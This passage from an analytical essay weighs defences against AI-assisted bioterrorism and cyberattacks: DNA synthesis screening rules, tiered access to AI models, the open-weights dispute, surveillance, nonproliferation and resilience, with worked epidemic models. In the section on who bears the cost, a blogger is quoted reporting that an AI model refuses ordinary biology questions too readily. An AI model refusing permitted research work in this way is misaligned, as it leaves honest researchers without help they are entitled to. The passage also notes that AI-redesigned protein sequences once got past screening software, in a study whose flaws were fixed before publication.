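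The case against Ivins also depends on ruling out his colleagues. More than 100 people may have had access to spores from the flask, and the FBI said it had investigated and excluded all the others. But investigators can suspect the wrong person even in a small group of specialists. They had earlier spent years focused on Steven Hatfill, another former Fort Detrick scientist, before the government cleared him and paid a settlement worth $5.8 million.

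If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, no list of outside suspects would have stopped him, because he needed the spores for his job. If it was wrong, the use of the Ames strain still suggests that the spores came from one of the few laboratories that held it, though an outsider might have stolen a sample. In either case, the attacker probably benefited from access that an institution had granted for legitimate research.

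Better vetting might have caught Ivins. A panel led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff reviewed his medical records and concluded in 2011 that his history of mental illness should have disqualified him from secret work, but that the Army had not followed up on the information it had. The panel started from the FBI's account of his guilt, which may have made the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. Many people with psychiatric histories are harmless, so screening on that basis alone would have the same base-rate problem as a watchlist.

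Laboratories can reduce the danger without predicting who will attack. They can require two people to be present when anyone handles the most dangerous germs, and they can record who enters and when. Inventories are less useful for detecting stolen germs than stolen uranium, because a scientist can take a tiny sample of a culture, leaving no obvious gap in the stock, and grow more.

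## Screening buyers of synthetic DNA and users of advanced AI

A watchlist covers only who someone is. A company that makes DNA to order, or runs an AI model for customers, can also look at what a customer wants and ask why. The questions of who, what and why each rely on a different kind of list, and each list is incomplete.

### Who, what and why

Screeners can check people against lists of convicted criminals, terrorist suspects or, in a stricter system, approved customers, and can check things against lists of banned rifle types or the genetic sequences of known pathogens. To judge purpose, somebody has to decide which uses are acceptable, as Australia did when it ruled out self-defence as a reason to own a gun.

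| Question | Gun sale | DNA order | AI request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | Age, criminal record, court orders | Identity and institution | Identity or employer of the account holder |
| What do they want? | Type of weapon | Sequence, compared with known pathogens and toxins | Subject of the request and the detail it asks for |
| Why do they want it? | A reason the law accepts, such as hunting | Research that fits the customer's work | An accepted use, such as testing one's own network |

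A list of known dangers misses any that nobody has recorded, such as an attacker with no criminal record or a harmful sequence that does not occur in nature. A list of accepted uses blocks legitimate work that nobody thought to include, and an attacker can get past it by lying about his plans.

Screening is more useful when it considers both who is asking and what they are asking for. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, and a supplier can confirm that the laboratory exists and does that kind of work. The same order from a private address would need an explanation. Someone who asks an AI model how to break into a hospital's computers may be a thief or the hospital's own security consultant, and the request alone may not show which.

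### How suppliers check a DNA order

A customer orders DNA by sending its sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and posts it. Some laboratories have benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on site. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how suppliers usually screen orders. The supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, considers whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily.

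Specialists call a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin a "sequence of concern". The US health agency ASPR recommends in *Synthetic nucleic acid screening* that suppliers verify that everyone who receives one is legitimate, and that all parties keep records of the transfer. An order that matches a sequence of concern is only a reason to look more closely, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, and most people who order a pathogen's genes are studying it.

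Comparing sequences with a list works less well when they resemble nothing on it. To address this, an American standard was due to require suppliers, from 13 October 2026, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*). Eleven days before that deadline, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. A computer can easily measure how alike two sequences are, but biologists often cannot tell from an unfamiliar sequence what it would do in a living body.

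AI has made the problem more pressing. In August 2026, researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. These viruses infect bacteria and may help researchers develop new treatments, but the study shows that AI can contribute to the design of a complete virus.

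A study in *Science* in October 2025 had already found, in computer-based tests, that some protein sequences redesigned by AI got past the screening software. The study did not show that any of these designs would have been dangerous. According to the Hindustan Times, the companies that make the software distributed fixes before the paper appeared.

The repair is good evidence that screening can adapt when researchers find a flaw before attackers do. One software maker can send a fix to every supplier that uses its product, whereas nobody can make the owners of a downloaded AI model update their copies. But the fix helps only at suppliers that screen orders and install it. The study also tested only the designs that AI could produce at the time, so somebody has to pay for new tests and updates as the design tools improve.

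### Which duties are binding

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA. It replaced a 2024 framework that relied largely on suppliers vouching for themselves. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

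To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and will test software and suppliers by posing as an adversary. A new benchtop machine must not run a job unless verified software has authorised it, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

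A buyer who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against their whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise purchases.

The screening requirements depend on federal funding. They cover a scientist who orders through a government-funded laboratory, but not a company, private laboratory or individual without federal funding, so they miss the self-funded loner in Righetti's model. NTI notes that suppliers with both kinds of customer may choose to screen everyone, although nothing requires them to. Suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

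*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, relays several specialists' reactions to the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to take back old machines but does not require it. On this point it is weaker than Australia's rifle ban, which made owners give up guns they already had.

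In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which went to the Senate's commerce committee. It would require all suppliers that sell to American customers to screen, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Large American suppliers support a rule for the whole market because firms that screen now compete with firms that avoid the expense. The House also has a bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in 2027. States have done little to fill the gap. California's law, for example, applies only to the California State University, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key policies* page.

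British suppliers have no specific legal duty to screen. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses everyone who makes or uses synthetic DNA in the country, but the minister Lord Vallance described it as voluntary in a written answer of February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). Officials have since surveyed how widely people follow it. In July, ministers in Keir Starmer's government promised in the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (UK government, 2026) to decide within twelve months whether to put the guidance into law. That government has since left office, so its successor will have to decide.

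The European Union has no screening law yet, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with common rules on screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. One of the Commission's reasons, given in a text published by the Council of the EU, is that national rules differ or do not exist. According to *Bridging the gap*, a mid-2026 briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, governments had agreed a position only on an accompanying directive, and full negotiations on the main regulation had not begun.

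An Austrian parliamentary committee was still debating the proposal in October. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that all parties broadly supported the proposal's aims, but one member opposed new bureaucratic hurdles, and another cited a warning from Austria's regions about giving the Commission more power. Screening is a small part of a bill meant mainly to help European biotechnology grow, so disputes about other parts could delay screening.

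### How much coverage would be enough

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain, and it wants companies and governments to limit what they disclose so that an attacker cannot easily tell which suppliers are lax.

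If the 90 per cent refers to the suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. Stopping 72 per cent of attempts would make the average wait for a successful one about 3.6 times as long, which is useful but far short of the reduction needed in the tail-risk model. The real effect could be larger, because big suppliers fill more orders than small ones, and because a person who fears being caught may not order at all if he can't tell which suppliers will report him. This deterrent would be weaker against someone who doesn't mind being caught.

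An American law could not meet these targets worldwide. ChinaTalk puts China's share of DNA suppliers at about 34 per cent, so if no Chinese supplier screened, worldwide coverage could not exceed 66 per cent. It recommends that Washington and Beijing discuss screening in their talks on AI, because neither has a strong reason to oppose screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules without a treaty to keep selling to American customers. That seems plausible for suppliers with many American customers, but those that sell only at home would have no such reason to adopt the rules.

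### Tiered access to AI models

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can give customers different levels of access. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic released one model with two levels of safeguards, under the names Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

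In such a system, the public version decides whether to help mainly by what the user asks for. It has to treat strangers alike, so it turns down some honest people to avoid helping attackers who make the same requests. For a more capable version, the AI company can also ask who the customer is and why they need it. A power company's security team could then use a model to look for flaws in its own systems, even if the model would refuse the same request from an unknown user.

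Tiered access suits cybersecurity better than biology, because defenders can use early access to repair their systems, while a vaccine still takes time to test and manufacture.

The restricted tier has the same insider problem as a high-security laboratory, since a trusted person can misuse their access or let someone else use it. A small group helps because the company can watch each member more closely.

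### What a company can do after the sale

A DNA supplier sees every new order from a customer and can refuse the next one, although it cannot recall what it has already shipped. A gun dealer, by contrast, judges the buyer only once. If the buyer later threatens someone, the dealer will probably never hear of it and has no power to take the gun back.

A company that hosts an AI model can do more, because it can review each request, manually or with software, before the model answers, and look for patterns over weeks that no single question would reveal. If a customer who gained access to study computer security begins asking about a particular hospital's network, the company can ask for an explanation or close the account. It can also tighten the rules for everyone overnight when someone discovers a new danger.

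The new American rule for benchtop DNA machines borrows part of this arrangement, because the check on each job continues after the sale.

This kind of supervision depends on the company judging its users correctly, but it sees only their conversations, and a novelist, a student and a poisoner may all ask how a toxin works. The company also sees only its own customers, so a person it bans could move to another service. AI companies could prevent this by sharing lists of people they had banned, but someone banned by mistake would then lose access everywhere. This would create the same due process problem as the no-fly list, with private companies making the decisions.

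Investigators could narrow their search, as with a watchlist, by looking for people who have both asked an AI model about a dangerous virus and placed a DNA order that triggered an alert. Under the new policy, verified screeners will report flagged DNA orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. For this to work, AI companies would also have to give the authorities information about their users' conversations.

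### Who bears the cost

The people most likely to lose access are honest people whose work looks dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that Anthropic's fear of bioterrorism shows in how quickly Claude Fable "seizes up" at a biology question, although he adds that it has since become slightly more graceful. A student who gets a needless refusal can open a textbook, but a researcher who had planned to use the model for months of work on a disease loses more. That loss is harder to count than the harm from an attack, because nobody records the experiments that did not happen.

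Identity checks favour people with recognised employers. A professor can give a university address, while an independent security researcher or a two-person company may have little to show except past work. Fixed costs also put small buyers at a disadvantage. If a supplier spent $100 verifying each new customer and passed on the cost, a first order of $10,000 would cost 1 per cent more, while a $100 order would cost twice as much. The cheap and easy access that Monrad and colleagues demand is therefore needed to make screening fair, as well as to accommodate industry.

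Laboratories in poorer countries face both problems, because a foreign supplier may never have heard of their institution and they have less money for compliance. The Hindustan Times article proposes that India help laboratories at home and across the Global South maintain biosecurity safeguards affordably, as it has done with digital identity and payments. That would reduce the cost of compliance, though foreign suppliers would still have to trust those safeguards. Access to restricted AI models is a harder problem, because a hospital in Lagos may face the same hackers as one in Boston but is less likely to be in the small group an American company chooses.

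Screening also collects sensitive information. A DNA order can reveal unpublished research or a trade secret, and American suppliers will have to keep records for years. Conversations with an AI model can be far more revealing, because people use the same service for work, health and private troubles. A company can reduce the intrusion by having software look for a few serious dangers and letting staff read only what the software flags. But the company still holds the rest of the data, which a government or a thief may try to obtain.

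Tiered access gives AI companies a power that gun dealers lack. A lawful buyer turned away by one dealer can go to another, but only a few companies have the most capable models. Those companies can decide which researchers, firms or governments get them first, and may have commercial reasons to refuse a rival. Published criteria, appeals to someone outside the company and independent audits would limit that power. Companies could publish all of these without disclosing where their checks are weakest, which Monrad and colleagues want to withhold.

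### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open-weight models object to this arrangement because customers of a hosted service have only what the company allows, and the company can withdraw it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that only an open-weight model can truly be the user's property, and he fears that without such models people could end up as "corporate serfs". He describes an open letter in which Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies support open weights. OpenAI evidently sees no contradiction between signing the letter and restricting Astra, and there may be none if the open-weight models it has in mind are less capable than Astra.

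Critics reply that open weights remove every check described above, including the model's own refusals. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, said it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". That condition could soon exclude the best of them, since, according to Alexander, the industry expects open-weight models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year.

Alexander doubts that open weights can last but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. He argues that governments rarely prepare for a disaster but react strongly after a small one. AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, and most bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups have killed nobody. He therefore expects a minor attack to come first and frighten governments into acting.

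Alexander acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is advancing so fast, that there may be no minor attack between the time AI offers modest help and the time it offers very strong help. Righetti's estimates give some support to this objection. His main scenario with AI help implies about a 5 per cent chance of an attack each year, so if the gap were two years, the chance of no such attack would be about 90 per cent. Alexander expects attempts to become more common as they become deadlier, and thinks hacking alone will alarm the public. An attack with a germ that does not spread, which Righetti leaves out, could also serve as a warning.

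A ban imposed after a warning still could not retrieve the models already in circulation. Waiting for a warning is a reasonable gamble for hacking if early attacks do limited damage and defenders learn from them. It is a worse gamble for pandemics, because the model that prompted the warning might already be capable enough to help someone cause a catastrophe.

DNA screening matters more if open weights cannot be controlled. A person with an unsupervised model still needs physical materials, and a supplier can check an order without knowing which model, if any, the customer used. ChinaTalk reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and other signatories asked the United States to make suppliers screen orders before filling them. DNA suppliers would bear most of the expense, so the AI companies were asking another industry to pay for a safeguard against a danger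 that their own products increase, but their argument is sound. Cybersecurity has no equivalent checkpoint, because an attacker may not need to order anything.

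## What containment would require

DNA screening and tiered access each protect against one route to an attack, and nobody expects either to stop every attacker. Writers who want more protection disagree about how to get it. A government could try to intercept everyone who begins preparing an attack, keep the dangerous capability from spreading, slow its spread while others build defences, or limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

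### Intercepting every attacker

Bostrom arrives at mass surveillance by ruling out gentler options. Stopping all technological progress would mean ending invention everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. But he favours avoiding particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could allow weapons material to be made in a smaller plant or with less energy.

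Changing what people want would not help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the group of people willing to carry out such attacks, would reduce the risk from easily used weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a new weapon will be, so he treats it as roughly equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Cutting the number of willing attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would help only if civilisation could survive 4,000 attacks but not 8,000. It would make no difference if a single attacker could destroy civilisation. A halving covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six powers of ten, the chance that halving the number of attackers would save civilisation is about 5 to 10 per cent.

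That leaves what he calls preventive policing, in which states would watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who started preparing an act of mass destruction. Whether this could work depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether an observer can distinguish them from lawful activity. Police would have a good chance of catching five people who spend a year building a bulky bomb. Growing a dangerous germ also takes time but can look like ordinary laboratory work, and a cyberattack may look like ordinary computer use.

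To show how far surveillance could go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that transmit continuously. AI software analyses the wearer's movements and surroundings and sends anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or dispatch a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Encryption doesn't give wearers privacy, because the cameras record what they type and read. Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For eight billion people that is about $1.1 trillion a year, though he thinks savings on police, courts and prisons could exceed the cost.

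Even very accurate software would raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officials would face 8,000 false alarms a day, or nearly three million a year. They might resolve most of these with a short conversation. But Bostrom also mentions that states without universal monitoring might try locking up anyone who appears to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. At that threshold, a state could imprison as many as 99 harmless people for every attacker. He expects that the public would accept such a ratio after attackers had destroyed a few cities.

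Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs, and make everyone more guarded and conventional. It would also require a global authority, since a pandemic could start in any country that refused to watch its citizens. If an ideology or interest group captured that authority, there might be no rival government left to try something better. Bostrom claims only that the vulnerable world hypothesis adds a reason for surveillance, which is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not conclude that surveillance would be worth these dangers.

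Waiting for a clear threat before building a surveillance system might not work, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread within days. Bostrom therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism" that a later government could use. To reduce that danger, the system could require approval from several independent bodies for each use and hide faces and names until an investigator needed them. He adds that building a system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

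In his Overcoming Bias post, Hanson objects that Bostrom looked for new benefits of stronger government but not for new harms. He argues that anyone planning for unlikely disasters that strong government would prevent should also consider unlikely disasters that it would cause, though he thinks weighing the two may be very hard. He cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, and worries that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, as they did with fears about nanotechnology.

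Bostrom can reply that he never claimed to have weighed everything, but he would then concede much of Hanson's point. A surveillance state that nobody could overthrow might last for centuries, so any calculation of tail risks should include it along with the pandemic it is meant to prevent.

Nielsen also doubts that the benefit would outweigh the harm. He suspects there are other solutions, though he does not say which is most promising. But he thinks it is worth asking whether a surveillance system could increase liberty, and he proposes work on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's. He is somewhat encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the typical citizen, yet he sees surprisingly little abuse by technology companies. Most surveillance agencies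 have worked with little outside oversight or competition, so he expects better designs could prevent many of the worst abuses.

The comparison with Apple is limited because Apple's customers can buy a different phone and Apple cannot arrest anyone. A system that had to catch every attacker could not let people opt out and would need the power to detain them. Those features made the secret police dangerous. Nielsen's guarantees would have to hold even under the government most tempted to break them.

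### Keeping dangerous AI from spreading

Nonproliferation restricts the capability itself, so there is no need to monitor everyone who might use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this for AI. They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI that can help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure should be restricted.

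Hendrycks and colleagues' plan includes "compute security", which means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from terrorists and hostile states. Sellers would need a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. A chip could also use signal delays to estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if someone had moved it to the wrong country. They expect such features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

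"Information security" protects trained models and research ideas from thieves and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to be able to keep out a well-resourced terrorist group, but think that keeping out the most capable states could take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction could be far more dangerous than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists could download a released model. They therefore suggest an international agreement against releasing the parameters of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

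The rest of the plan covers models that companies run for customers. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when its internal processing starts to involve weapons. Identity checks would let trusted researchers get more access. Governments would test the safeguards, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that traditional licensing could keep up with practices that change every year. They suggest making developers presumptively liable for part of the damage when someone uses their models to cause serious harm.

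Toner agrees that there are few other options for someone who wants to indefinitely prevent dangerous AI from spreading, but she objects to the goal because holding back a fixed capability grows more invasive and less effective each year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example of how quickly costs fall. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, according to one estimate, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had used, so a regulator trying to contain GPT-3's abilities would have gone from watching one company to watching dozens in four years.

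Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. This supports using chip controls to limit the most advanced models, but it does not answer Toner's point about fixed capabilities. Their proposed ban on releasing AI models with expert-level virology skills addresses that point better. Most potential attackers will never train a model, so an agreement among the few developers who can train one with these skills could keep it from millions of people.

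Such an agreement would last only while those developers remained few and all of them complied, since a single release would end it. Nonproliferation can therefore delay the spread of these capabilities, but how much that helps depends on what people do in the meantime.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

Toner would concentrate on the adaptation buffer, the period between when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it is widely available. Governments and companies can lengthen this period by delaying wide release, which she supports in a limited form, or by getting better at forecasting. Trials that measure how much AI helps people with laboratory work help with forecasting, as do companies' own warnings, such as OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

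Early forecasts matter because defences take time to build. Suppose it takes two years to protect a country's power companies against a new kind of attack, and open-weight models gain the ability to carry it out six months after the first closed model does. If work begins when the closed model appears, the defences will be 18 months late. A reliable forecast a year earlier would let work start sooner and cut the delay to six months. If the open release were also delayed by six months, the defences would be ready in time.

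Toner suggests what governments could do in the meantime, though she stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biology. For cybersecurity, they could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their defences, encourage companies to build the newest AI into widely used security software before attackers have anything as good, and plan for recovery from an attack on the whole economy. For biology, besides screening orders, they could fund vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many germs, prepare factories to scale up production, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring.

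Bostrom supports a similar idea, which he calls differential technological development. Even if every possible technology will be developed eventually, people can try to develop the protective ones before the dangerous ones, or at least soon after. For example, he would speed up work on monitoring outbreaks and filtering air. But he does not think this can solve the problem if a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon.

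The buffer may be too short, as Toner acknowledges. If AI advances so fast that society faces several new threats within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could be too much. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Operators of critical infrastructure may also find their systems extremely difficult to overhaul.

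Toner replies that people will still do more good by building defences in whatever time they have than by trying to restrict access indefinitely. This is a persuasive argument about priorities, but it doesn't guarantee that the defences will be ready. Replacing a hospital's old equipment or building a vaccine factory takes much longer than a lag of a few months. In biology, the need for laboratory skill adds some time to this lag, though nobody knows how much.

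Toner's disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation may be smaller than it looks. She finds that many of them, when pressed, expect very fast AI progress and want only to delay open releases by a year or two. A rule meant to last two years can be much less intrusive than a permanent one. She also suspects that some of them are at least as worried about AI escaping human control as about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable.

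### Making attacks less damaging

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on AI models act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the later ones, after a capability has been developed and has spread. In their scheme, "avoidance" makes dangerous use harder or more costly, "defence" stops that use from causing the initial harm, and "remedy" reduces the wider effects.

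They illustrate this with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance). It can teach staff to recognise fake emails and let very few people open sensitive files (defence). It can leave false documents on its computers, so a thief cannot trust what he has stolen (remedy).

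Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean society's capacity to keep adapting, which involves identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. They acknowledge that this can be slow. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience before resorting to "extraordinary" interventions. They list three features of such interventions: restricting people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdening people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypassing normal law-making, for example by executive order. An intervention need not have all three to be extraordinary, but the more it has, the stronger the justification they require. An emergency order against releasing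 open-weight models would have all three.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the history of the internet. Early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and getting better at installing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Some of the automated testing tools could find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

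For biological threats, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures are less of an alternative to access control than they seem. A law requiring every supplier to screen would have two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks, because it would burden companies that had harmed nobody in order to prevent an attack that had not happened.

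Governments spend less on resilience than its usefulness might suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Legislators must find the money, agencies must work together, and warnings must reach thousands of schools, hospitals and small utilities. In the United States, decades of added procedures and opportunities to block decisions have made this hard. Restricting a few AI companies is easier because the president can do much of it alone. It is also morally satisfying because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

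Nielsen argues that the market supplies too little safety because much of it is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they paid for it. A hospital that secures its network also protects the organisations connected to it, but pays the full cost itself. Nielsen suggests considering a tax on AI companies for the harms their products cause, similar to a carbon tax. The revenue could help pay for defences, though a government would struggle to set the rate for a catastrophe that has never happened.

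Hendrycks and colleagues object to this whole approach, arguing that some attacks will cause damage faster than society can recover. Researchers need time to develop a treatment for an engineered germ, and the germ multiplies while they work. Critical infrastructure has "patch lag", meaning that known flaws remain unfixed for years or even decades. This happens because the operator may be unable to switch the system off, the software's maker may have gone out of business, or a new version may not work with old equipment. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the problem to the American attempt during the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles. The shield cost a great deal and never became impenetrable.

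Kapoor and Narayanan answer that nonproliferation can also fail, and suddenly. One breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had built other defences. Both sides have a point, but the strength of each argument depends on the type of attack.

### A software attack on hospitals

In May 2017, a computer worm called WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, which run public hospitals and other services. Hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and some turned ambulances away. The worm relied on a tool that outsiders had obtained from the US National Security Agency and published online. Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, but many NHS organisations had not installed it.

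Surveillance of everyone in Britain would not have caught the attackers, whom the British and American governments later linked to North Korea. Only a global system could have caught them, and North Korea would be among the last countries to join. Nonproliferation had already failed, even though the tool belonged to one of the most secretive agencies in the world. AI could make similar tools available to many more people, and the lag between the best models and open-weight ones suggests that restricting the best models would delay this by months.

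The two months after Microsoft released its fix were an adaptation buffer. The worm could not use the flaw to infect computers that had the fix. To use those two months, hospitals needed staff to install the fix and permission to interrupt the machines.

Resilience limits the harm when a fix comes too late. Bernardi and colleagues mention backup power for hospitals and drills for restoring damaged systems. Hospitals can also keep offline copies of patient records, practise working on paper and agree to take one another's patients. Partial protection is still valuable, because each hospital that keeps working can treat its own patients and help with others. If 90 out of 100 hospitals are protected, the other ten can send urgent cases to them. But if an attack closes all the hospitals in a region at once, patients will have nowhere nearby to go and many more will die.

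### A deliberately caused epidemic

An epidemic can keep growing after the attacker has stopped, so preventing the release matters much more than it would for an attack whose harm ends when the attacker stops. Surveillance is the only one of the four strategies that aims to prevent every release, but it would have to work in every country. Nonproliferation could reduce the number of people able to make the germ, and DNA screening could stop some of those who tried, but both would mainly delay a release.

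| Strategy | Software attack on hospitals | Deliberately caused epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting every attacker | Weak if the attacker is abroad | Could prevent a release, but only if every country took part |
| Nonproliferation | Probably delays wider access by months | May delay it for longer, because attackers also need laboratory skill |
| Using the adaptation buffer | Gives hospitals time to install fixes | Gives time to prepare vaccines and equipment, which may take years |
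| Resilience | Keeps hospitals working or restores them sooner | Works if the response is fast enough to stop the spread |

A fast response could change the scale of the disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a release infects 100 people, each infected person infects three others five days later, and 1 per cent of infected people die. In a standard model of an unchecked epidemic, such a disease eventually infects about 94 per cent of the population, so about 75 million of the world's eight billion people would die.

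Now suppose protective masks halve the number of people each patient infects, and isolating the sick halves it again. The average falls from 3 to 0.75, so each round of infections is smaller than the last and the epidemic dies out. The table shows how much the outcome depends on when these measures take effect.

| Response takes effect | Infected by then | Infected in total | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
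| Day 20 | 12,100 | 36,400 | About 360 |
| Day 35 | 328,000 | 984,000 | About 9,800 |
| Day 50 | 8.9 million | 26.6 million | About 270,000 |

Every 15 days of delay multiplies the death toll by about 27. Early detection therefore saves many lives if a country can act on the warning. Stockpiled protective equipment is especially useful at this stage because it can work before a treatment or vaccine exists.

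Vaccines matter later, because people cannot wear masks and isolate indefinitely. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, a perfect vaccine has to reach two-thirds of the population to stop the epidemic from growing. If masks have already halved the spread, vaccinating one-third is enough. During Covid-19, scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and mass vaccinations began that December. On that timetable, the other measures would have to contain the spread for most of a year, so factories that could produce a vaccine in three months would make the plan much more realistic.

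The calculation favors defenders because it assumes that every affected country acts on the same day, that people keep following the rules, and that the disease is moderately contagious. If each person infected six others instead of three, the same measures would reduce that number only to 1.5, and the epidemic would keep growing. A country would then need better masks or cleaner indoor air to control it.

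Within those limits, defences of this kind could move a contagious germ from the tail-risk model into the mass-casualty model. If a country could reliably hold the toll to thousands, an access control that stopped nine attempts in ten would save lives roughly in proportion to the attempts it stopped, as it does with guns. In Righetti's model, such defences would lower both the chance that a release starts an epidemic and the average number of deaths. They might also discourage people who would attack only if they could kill nearly everyone.

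### Progress on defences in 2025 and 2026

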